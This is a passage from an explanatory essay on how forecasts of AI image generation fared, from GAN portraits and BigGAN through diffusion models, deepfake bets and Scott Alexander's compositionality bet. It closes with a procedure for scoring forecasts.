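Accuracy in the invented example stops at 50%, but real results can go lower. Gray and colleagues showed people pairs of faces, one real and one from StyleGAN3, and asked which was not real. Without training, people of ordinary ability were right 42% of the time (a d-prime of about −0.3), so they mistook the generated face for the real one more often than not. Untrained super-recognisers were right 54% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. In groups that had first spent about five minutes learning what to look for, people of ordinary ability were right 48% of the time and super-recognisers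 64%.

There is also no single threshold that every generator has to cross. Whether people can tell generated faces from real ones depends on the generator, the choice of pictures and the test. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, participants were right only 41% of the time about pictures that included faces from ChatGPT. But in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, people called real faces real more often than they called faces from a diffusion model real.

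This explanation applies more to the public than to specialists. Someone who judged only whether a picture was convincing would have noticed little improvement before 2017. But specialists could tell that GANs were improving before the images fooled people, because they could see differences between bad images. That is why the unrecognisable CIFAR-10 pictures of 2014 excited Goodfellow and his colleagues.

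### Methods, computing power, data and researchers grew together

A forecaster who tracks one cause of progress will underestimate the result if several others are growing too. In BigGAN, for example, larger batches multiplied the previous record Inception Score of 52.5 by 1.46, wider layers multiplied the result by a further 1.21, and design changes by a further 1.07. Together these factors multiplied the score by 1.89, to about 99.

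The equal-ratio forecast for the next record was 74.9, and larger batches alone raised the score to 76.9. The forecast would therefore have been nearly right if the team had published after that first improvement, but it was too low because the paper included three. Forecasters can't tell from published records that a team with a large cluster is about to combine several changes.

The growing number of researchers made such combinations more likely. The joint effect of inputs is also harder to predict when they depend on one another, as network width and the amount of data did for BigGAN.

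Computing power is the easiest of these inputs to track, but it would have been a poor guide to progress in portraits. The World Economic Forum's *How has AI developed over the years and what's next?* shows the computation used to train notable AI systems doubling about every six months since 2010, compared with about every 20 months before. At the faster rate, computation would have grown fivefold in the fourteen months between Progressive GAN and StyleGAN. StyleGAN used only 1.75 times as much GPU time as Progressive GAN, so the improvement in portraits between the two models cannot have come mainly from the general growth in computing.

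A more serious problem is that the same inputs were growing across much of AI, including areas that barely sped up. Brundage and colleagues wrote in 2018 that many research areas, including much of robotics, had changed far less over the previous decade than image generation had. The same unevenness appears within a single generator. Zhou and colleagues compared BigGAN with SN-GAN, a model that used spectral normalisation, on five kinds of ImageNet picture. These are the judges' error rates, without truncation:

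| Subject | SN-GAN | BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Samoyed dogs | 5.8% | 19.7% |
| Libraries | 13.6% | 22.9% |
| Lemons | 12.0% | 20.2% |
| French horns | 3.6% | 6.9% |
| Baseball players | 2.8% | 2.2% |

BigGAN learned all these subjects in the same training run, with the same hardware and design. Yet the judges' error rate more than tripled for Samoyeds and did not rise for baseball players. Growing inputs help to explain why GAN images improved quickly overall, but not why images of some subjects improved and others did not.

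### Faces were easier than people assumed

Drawing a realistic picture seems to require understanding what is in it. A painter who didn't know that people have two ears, or that light has a source, would soon make a mistake. Anyone who applied this reasoning to computers would have expected realistic images to arrive late, perhaps only after machines had acquired a good deal of common sense.

If portraits needed much less than that, the most regular subjects should have become convincing first, and they did. Salimans and colleagues found in 2016 that people could pick out generated handwritten digits only 52.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Small celebrity faces reached that point in December 2018 and selected large portraits did a year later, while judges could still recognize most of BigGAN's objects as generated.

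It also follows that generators should have become convincing while still making mistakes that no one who understood faces would make. In 2019, Goodfellow said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that generated people had eyes of different colours far more often than real people do. He suggested giving the model the fact that faces are roughly symmetrical, perhaps through a database of facts, so that it did not have to learn this from photographs. StyleGAN2 came out later that year without such a database, and selected portraits from it passed as real.

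Face collections also removed much of the difficulty. Goodfellow explained that a GAN trained without class labels tends to produce something like grass, water, brick or dirt. The main object often fills only part of an ImageNet photograph, so the generator doesn't necessarily learn "that the object is the star of the show". Face collections avoided this problem because their portraits were cropped and aligned.

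A forecaster could have used some of this in advance. Brundage and colleagues listed signs that AI is likely to do well at a task, including plenty of examples of people doing it successfully, quick signals of progress, and a solution that doesn't require "common sense" or a broad model of the world. By that list, centred portraits look much more promising than crowded scenes. However, they did not apply the list to portraits, and their report appeared four months after Progressive GAN.

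There are two reasons to be careful with this explanation. First, nobody in the record says realistic faces would require understanding the scene. Radford and others thought photo-realism was far off, but they didn't give that reason. Second, specialists may have known from the start that faces were easy, as Goodfellow's later remarks about the Toronto faces suggest.

Researchers may also have been able to judge which image collections were "easy" only in hindsight. Odena called their beliefs about which were easiest "folklore", and said they had reached them through the "laborious and noisy process" of training GANs on one collection after another. Some attributed ImageNet's difficulty to its irregular pictures and others to its large number of classes. They had no theory for predicting from the photographs alone how well a GAN would do. There was even a good argument that faces would be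 hard, because people are so sensitive to small faults in them.

Of the five explanations, this one best accounts for the order in which images of different subjects became convincing, but it accounts less well for what researchers believed.

### Hindsight and the choice of example

All five explanations benefit from hindsight. If GANs had stalled in 2016, when the objects they generated were still wobbly, we could easily have explained that too, by pointing out that training was unstable, theory didn't guarantee that it would settle, researchers had barely begun to measure progress, and people notice the smallest fault in a face. All of that was true in 2016, and most of it was still true in 2018. Nobody could have used these facts to predict whether GANs would succeed, because they fit both success and failure.

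A better test of an explanation is whether someone could have used it to predict the pace beforehand. Of the five explanations, only the trend in scores gives a numerical forecast. Depending on the starting point and method, that forecast ranged from about 58 to 84, while the actual score was 98.8. Someone who considered the regularity of the subject might have predicted that portraits would come before crowds, but could not have predicted the dates.

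Selection is a separate problem, because the row of faces became famous for its striking change. A row of generated baseball players from 2018 would have looked much less impressive, and nobody would have used it to argue that AI advances faster than experts expect. Brundage and colleagues had given a similar warning about popular AI tasks in general.

Selective reporting can make even perfectly calibrated forecasters look bad. The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues asked about 32 milestones. Suppose a hypothetical panel had correctly given each milestone a date by which it had a 10% chance of happening. On average, about three of the 32 would still happen by their dates. If the milestones were independent, the chance of at least one doing so would be 97%. Someone who later described only that milestone could make the panel seem badly surprised.

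Real milestones are not independent. The same methods drive progress on many of them, so several may come early together, or none may. To find out whether experts generally underestimate progress, we would have to count the late milestones as well as the early ones. Brundage's own forecasts for 2017 are a small example, since all four that failed had overestimated progress.

The sceptical argument weakens the row of faces as evidence about experts, but it doesn't account for the improvement in the pictures. Progress also accelerated outside that series, which people had chosen for its looks. On ImageNet, where many of the pictures were still obviously wrong, BigGAN's Inception Score without truncation was between 17% and 45% higher than one would have projected from the two previous records.

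## How later forecasts about synthetic images turned out

By mid-2018, people who followed synthetic images had seen GANs go from grey smudges to megapixel portraits. Several of the next forecasts predicted too much progress too soon. If earlier forecasts had underestimated the pace because nobody had seen such progress before, the later ones should have been more accurate.

### A cocktail bet on a political deepfake

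A deepfake is a video altered or generated by machine-learning software to show someone doing or saying something they did not. According to Scientific American, the name comes from a Reddit account that posted face-swapped pornography in late 2017. By the summer of 2018, many people worried about how deepfakes might affect elections.

In June 2018, a group of researchers bet on whether a deepfake would disrupt an electoral campaign somewhere in the world before the end of the year. IEEE Spectrum covered the wager, and Political Wire's *Will Deepfakes Disrupt the Midterm Elections* (2018) quotes Wired's account of the terms. The video had to get more than 2 million views before anyone debunked it. Rebecca Crootof, a law researcher at Yale, bet that this would happen and would win a Manhattan cocktail if it did. Tim Hwang, who later wrote a primer and forecast on deepfakes for a NATO research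 centre, bet against it. No video that met the terms seems to be on record, so Crootof apparently lost.

The bet's terms were unusually clear, but they covered much more than the technology, so someone could be right about the software and still lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 90% chance that software could make a convincing clip, a 50% chance that someone would then use it against a candidate, and a 20% chance that the clip would reach 2 million views before anyone exposed it. The chance of all three would be 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 9%.

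### Hao Li's six to twelve months

On 18 September 2019, at a conference at MIT, the University of Southern California computer scientist Hao Li demonstrated software that put Vladimir Putin's face on a magazine editor in real time. TechSpot (2019) found the result not particularly convincing. Li said at the conference that "perfect and virtually undetectable" deepfakes were a few years away. Two days later, Li said on CNBC that they were six to twelve months away.

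When asked to explain, Li said that recent developments had led him to "recalibrate", Business Insider reported. He named Zao, a Chinese phone app that put users' faces into film and television scenes. He said the remaining work was "only a matter of training with more data and implementing it". Li told WBUR that Zao could make very convincing deepfakes from a single picture, and that progress in graphics and AI was speeding up such applications.

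Zao can't fully explain why Li shortened his estimate, because the app came out on 30 August, almost three weeks before he told the conference "a few years". He may have been estimating different things. Business Insider describes the shorter estimate as the time until "perfectly real" videos were accessible to everyday people, while the longer one was about fakes that were almost undetectable. But on CNBC he also said there would soon be no way to detect deepfakes, so the two estimates overlap.

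Li's deadline fell between March and September 2020. By then Facebook had banned some deepfakes and Twitter had announced that it would do the same, as Knowable Magazine reported, but those decisions are evidence of concern about the videos, not of their quality. In June 2020 Facebook announced that the best entry in its contest for detection software had correctly classified about 65% of previously unseen videos. That is poor, though better than guessing, and the contest's videos were not the best that anyone could make. Li set no test for the forecast, so nobody can score it exactly. Still, nothing suggests that ordinary users could make undetectable videos by September 2020, and the original estimate of two or three years was probably better.

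Li also told WBUR, "We were all caught by surprise." In context, he seems to have meant that researchers developing realistic avatars had not expected their work to lead to deepfakes. The remark is more about how people used the technology than how fast it improved.

According to Futurism, Li and Hany Farid were already working on a way to identify fakes that "assumes that deepfakes will be perfect". That plan made sense whether perfection was one year away or five, so a forecast of perfect deepfakes could be useful even if its date was wrong.

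### How diffusion models overtook GANs

The success of GANs also encouraged people to assume that GANs would remain the leading method. This was a natural expectation when they held most of the records, though nobody seems to have written it down as a forecast with a date.

Diffusion models ended GANs' lead in image generation. To train one, researchers mix a photograph with a random amount of noise and have a network predict the noise. The training penalty is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the noise they added. Once trained, the network turns pure noise into a picture step by step. Unlike in a GAN, only one network learns, and its task stays the same throughout training.

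Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, suggested two reasons why diffusion models still trailed GANs on ImageNet. Researchers had spent years refining GAN designs, and GANs could trade variety for quality through truncation. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore improved the network, partly by borrowing building blocks from BigGAN, which lowered FID in their tests from 13.2 to 10.2. They then gave diffusion models their own version of truncation, called classifier guidance:

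1. Train a classifier to recognise objects in noisy pictures.
2. At each step of removing noise, calculate which small changes to the picture would make the classifier more confident that it shows the requested object.
3. Shift the picture in that direction, by an amount that depends on a setting called the scale.

The scale works like an exponent on the classifier's probability. Suppose the classifier gives one possible picture a 90% chance of being a dog and another 60%. At a scale of 1, guidance raises the odds of the first over the second by a factor of 1.5. At a scale of 10, the factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the model mostly draws very typical dogs.

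The table compares the results with BigGAN-deep on ImageNet. Precision measures fidelity, and recall measures variety.

| Width in pixels | Model | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | BigGAN-deep | 6.02 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| 128 | Diffusion | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 128 | Diffusion with guidance | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| 256 | BigGAN-deep | 6.95 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| 256 | Diffusion | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
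| 256 | Diffusion with guidance | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 512 | BigGAN-deep | 8.43 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| 512 | Diffusion | 23.24 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 512 | Diffusion with guidance | 7.72 | 0.87 | 0.42 |

Without guidance, the diffusion model was level with BigGAN-deep on the smallest pictures and clearly behind on the larger ones. Guidance put it ahead at every size. Its advantage was in variety, since BigGAN-deep still had higher precision at every size. Dhariwal and Nichol thought random samples from the two models looked about equally good, but theirs included things that BigGAN-deep's lacked, such as single flamingos and a fish with no one holding it. The lead over all GANs was also smaller than it appears in the table, because the GAN LOGAN had already reached 3.36 at 128 pixels.

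Diffusion models were much slower than GANs. The guided model took 250 steps to make each picture, while a GAN needs one. With 25 steps, the guided model's FID at 128 pixels was 5.98, almost the same as BigGAN-deep's.

*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) removed the need for a separate classifier by combining two noise estimates, one from a model given the subject of the image and one from a model without it. That year, systems such as DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion used diffusion to generate images from written descriptions. According to *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Kang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), GANs had been "the de facto choice" until then, and other methods replaced them "overnight".

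### Were GANs beaten or abandoned?

The usual explanation is that GANs were unstable and hard to scale. Dhariwal and Nichol wrote in 2021 that GANs often collapse without carefully chosen settings, which makes it difficult to enlarge them or apply them to new subjects. Goodfellow has said much the same.

The independent writer Gwern disputes this in the essay *GANs Didn’t Fail, They Were Abandoned*, arguing that hardly anyone had compared how the methods improve with more computing power, and that no such study existed for any GAN. The standard evidence of instability came from small models and small image collections, some of it from 2016, while BigGAN had been more stable on Google's much larger collection.

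In 2020 Gwern also took part in an informal test by a group of volunteers called Tensorfork, which combined several collections, including ImageNet, Flickr portraits and anime drawings, into a dataset of about 110 million images. Both StyleGAN2 and BigGAN trained on it without collapsing, but the pictures were poor. StyleGAN2 produced mostly "suggestive blobs" and a software bug held BigGAN back, so the test is evidence about stability but not about quality.

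Gwern asked researchers for examples of large GAN training runs that had failed, published or not, and received none. Andrew Brock, BigGAN's lead developer, said he had stopped working on GANs because his interests had changed, not because BigGAN had run into trouble. Gwern concluded that GANs lost out mainly because of fashion and chance, since the people who wanted to build very large models happened to prefer other methods.

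Kang and colleagues soon ran a better test by making a text-to-image version of StyleGAN2 about six times larger. Its FID on small images (lower is better) worsened from 29.9 to 34.1, and adding ordinary attention layers often made training collapse. They then lowered FID to 13.7 by redesigning the network, with changes that included a form of attention less sensitive to changes in its input and a discriminator that evaluates images at several sizes. A larger network and much longer training lowered it further to 9.2.

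The result was GigaGAN, which has a billion parameters and learned from web collections with billions of captioned pictures. The table compares it with diffusion models on a standard set of captions:

| Model | Method | Parameters (billions) | FID | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaGAN | GAN | 1.0 | 9.09 | 0.13 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Diffusion | 0.9 | 9.62 | 2.9 |
| DALL·E 2 | Diffusion | 5.5 | 10.39 | – |
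| Imagen | Diffusion | 3.0 | 7.27 | 9.1 |

GigaGAN generated images about 22 times as fast as Stable Diffusion and took less computing to train (4,783 GPU-days, compared with 6,250). But Kang and colleagues acknowledged that its images were less realistic than DALL·E 2's and matched the descriptions less well, even though GigaGAN had the lower FID. DALL·E 2 had more than five times as many parameters, so this comparison was also uneven.

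GigaGAN is evidence against the strong claim that GANs can't scale. It is weaker evidence against the idea that size alone makes them stable, because Kang and colleagues started from StyleGAN2. Gwern had already noted that StyleGAN2 works poorly on varied images, and the evidence that scale helps came mostly from BigGAN.

*Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2025) reports that simply enlarging the GAN left the generator's early layers underused and made training less stable. After both problems were corrected, the GAN reached an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet at 256 pixels, a record for one-step generators. R3GAN had also shown that a modern network could make GANs both simpler and better.

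Gwern was therefore largely right that GANs had not had a fair test by 2022. But GANs seem to need new fixes each time researchers enlarge them, which gave people who wanted very large models a good reason to choose another kind of model.

### Where adversarial training survives

GANs are now uncommon as complete generators, but a discriminator still helps train many image generators in 2026. Many diffusion models, for example, work on a compressed version of the image, which an autoencoder's decoder then turns back into pixels. The decoder's output can be blurry, as in a VAE, so researchers train it with a discriminator that checks whether small patches look real. *SpeeDiff* (2026) describes a diffusion model that uses this method, and *ProtoDiffusion* (2026) calls the practice standard.

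The other place is distillation, which trains a fast "student" model to do in one to four steps what a diffusion model does in dozens. With so few steps, pictures lose detail, and *NitroFusion2* (2026) explains that adversarial training can restore it. FLUX Schnell, a fast public model, used a method of this kind, according to *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026). A discriminator usually only assists some other training method, but *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) used it alone. The resulting one-step models had a better FID than the slower diffusion models they started from.

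Not all fast models need a discriminator. *Qwen-Image-Flash* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cut the number of network evaluations per picture from 80 to 4 by training a student model to match its teacher's distribution of images directly.

In 2019, a forecaster could have correctly predicted that adversarial training would still be useful in 2026, but not that GANs would lead image generation. Neither prediction would have covered how good the images would be.

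### Scott Alexander's bet

In 2022 Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet on what image generators of any kind would be able to do. DALL·E 2 could draw attractive pictures but mixed up the parts of a complicated description. If asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected a few months of research to solve most such problems. A commenter called Vitor replied that solving them would require a real internal model of the world, which was "the very heart of the issue".

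Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of the bet. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would make ten pictures for each of five descriptions, including the fox, a raven on a woman's shoulder with a key in its mouth, and a llama with a bell on its tail. Alexander would win $100 if at least three of the five descriptions had a picture that was right in every detail. Gwern would settle any disagreement.

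Three months later, Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* claimed victory based on images from Google's Imagen. Imagen did not generate images of people, so Alexander had replaced the people in the descriptions with robots. He judged that the images matched three descriptions: a cat in a top hat, the llama, and a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.

Readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI output, tested the claim. Its workers first tried to guess the descriptions from the pictures alone. Nobody mentioned a bell on the llama's tail, a farmer or a cathedral. Ten workers then compared the pictures with the descriptions. Most accepted the cat, they split evenly on the best llama, and none thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew the claim after the test.

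| Date | Model | Correct out of five | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL·E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL·E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander; Gwern agreed he had won |

Judges disagreed about Imagen 3 as well. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave it four out of five. By June 2025, GPT-4o had gotten all five right on the first try, which left little to dispute.

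Alexander won, but progress took much longer than the few months he had first expected. Other forecasters were also too optimistic about the timing. In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 forecasters together gave a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Surge AI's judge in 2023. Alexander mentions a figure of 62% from prediction markets. DALL·E 3 fell one description short of what the bet required.

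Extrapolating a simple trend would have done better. Surge AI's count rose from one in September 2022 to two in January 2024, and the same rate gives three in May 2025, just before the deadline. The measure is coarse because it uses only five descriptions, and it is easy to find a trend that fits afterwards, but the scores were public in January 2024.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, agreed in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won but rejected the broader claim that AI had mastered such descriptions. The five descriptions had been public for three years, so they or similar examples could have entered the training data. Marcus asked GPT-4o for new scenes, including a one-armed person beside a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had also found a long description that GPT-4o got wrong.

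Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. That forecast has a year left, and he didn't define "easy". Image generators have kept improving. In April 2026, Willison (2026) posted a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut who is riding a pelican on a bicycle. Like the five familiar descriptions, this one success can't settle the matter.

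### Forecasts of language benchmarks

These image forecasts mostly erred by being too early. Forecasts about language models from the same period erred the other way, as Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, documents. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest in which superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, predicted the best scores that models would reach by June 2022:

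| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57% | 68% |

Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the superforecasters did. A year later he published his own probabilistic forecasts for July 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle. Seeing a clear numerical miss seems to have improved his forecasts, although superforecasters were still underestimating progress on these benchmarks in late 2022.

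The contrast with images may be a selection effect, since people remember striking bets and misses. Even so, it shows that experts have no constant bias that a forecaster could simply correct for. Someone who had learned from GANs to expect everything sooner would have made better forecasts about the MATH benchmark in 2021 but worse ones about deepfakes in 2019.

### A procedure for a new forecast

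The following steps would have avoided many of the problems in these cases.

1. **Name the capability, not the method.** "Software will make a one-minute video that people can't tell from a recording" remains a useful forecast if a new method replaces diffusion. Keep the capability separate from what people will do with it, and forecast each on its own.
2. **Fix the test and the threshold.** Decide who will judge, how many attempts the model gets, what counts as success and when the test will take place. Use judges who have no stake in the result. If the test uses written descriptions, have someone write new ones and keep them secret until the deadline.
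3. **Plot the measure.** Run several older models through the same test and extend the trend in more than one way. If the answers differ widely, the forecast should be uncertain too. If only one or two results exist, say so.
4. **List the inputs.** Note how fast computing power, data, spending and the number of researchers are growing, and which teams could combine several improvements at once. Also list what could slow progress, such as a shortage of suitable training data.
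5. **Write down probabilities for several dates.** "Within a few years" can't be wrong in any useful way. "20% by the end of 2027 and 70% by the end of 2029" can.
6. **Score every forecast, including the dull ones.** The Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, works well for this. Lower is better.

Here is how three imaginary forecasters would have scored on Alexander's bet, which no model had won by the end of 2023 but one had by June 2025:

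| Forecaster | Chance by end of 2023 | Chance by June 2025 | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 90% | 99% | 0.41 |
| Sceptic | 5% | 10% | 0.41 |
| Moderate | 20% | 80% | 0.04 |

The enthusiast was right that a model would succeed, and the sceptic was right that it would not happen quickly. They scored the same because each was confidently wrong about one of the two dates.
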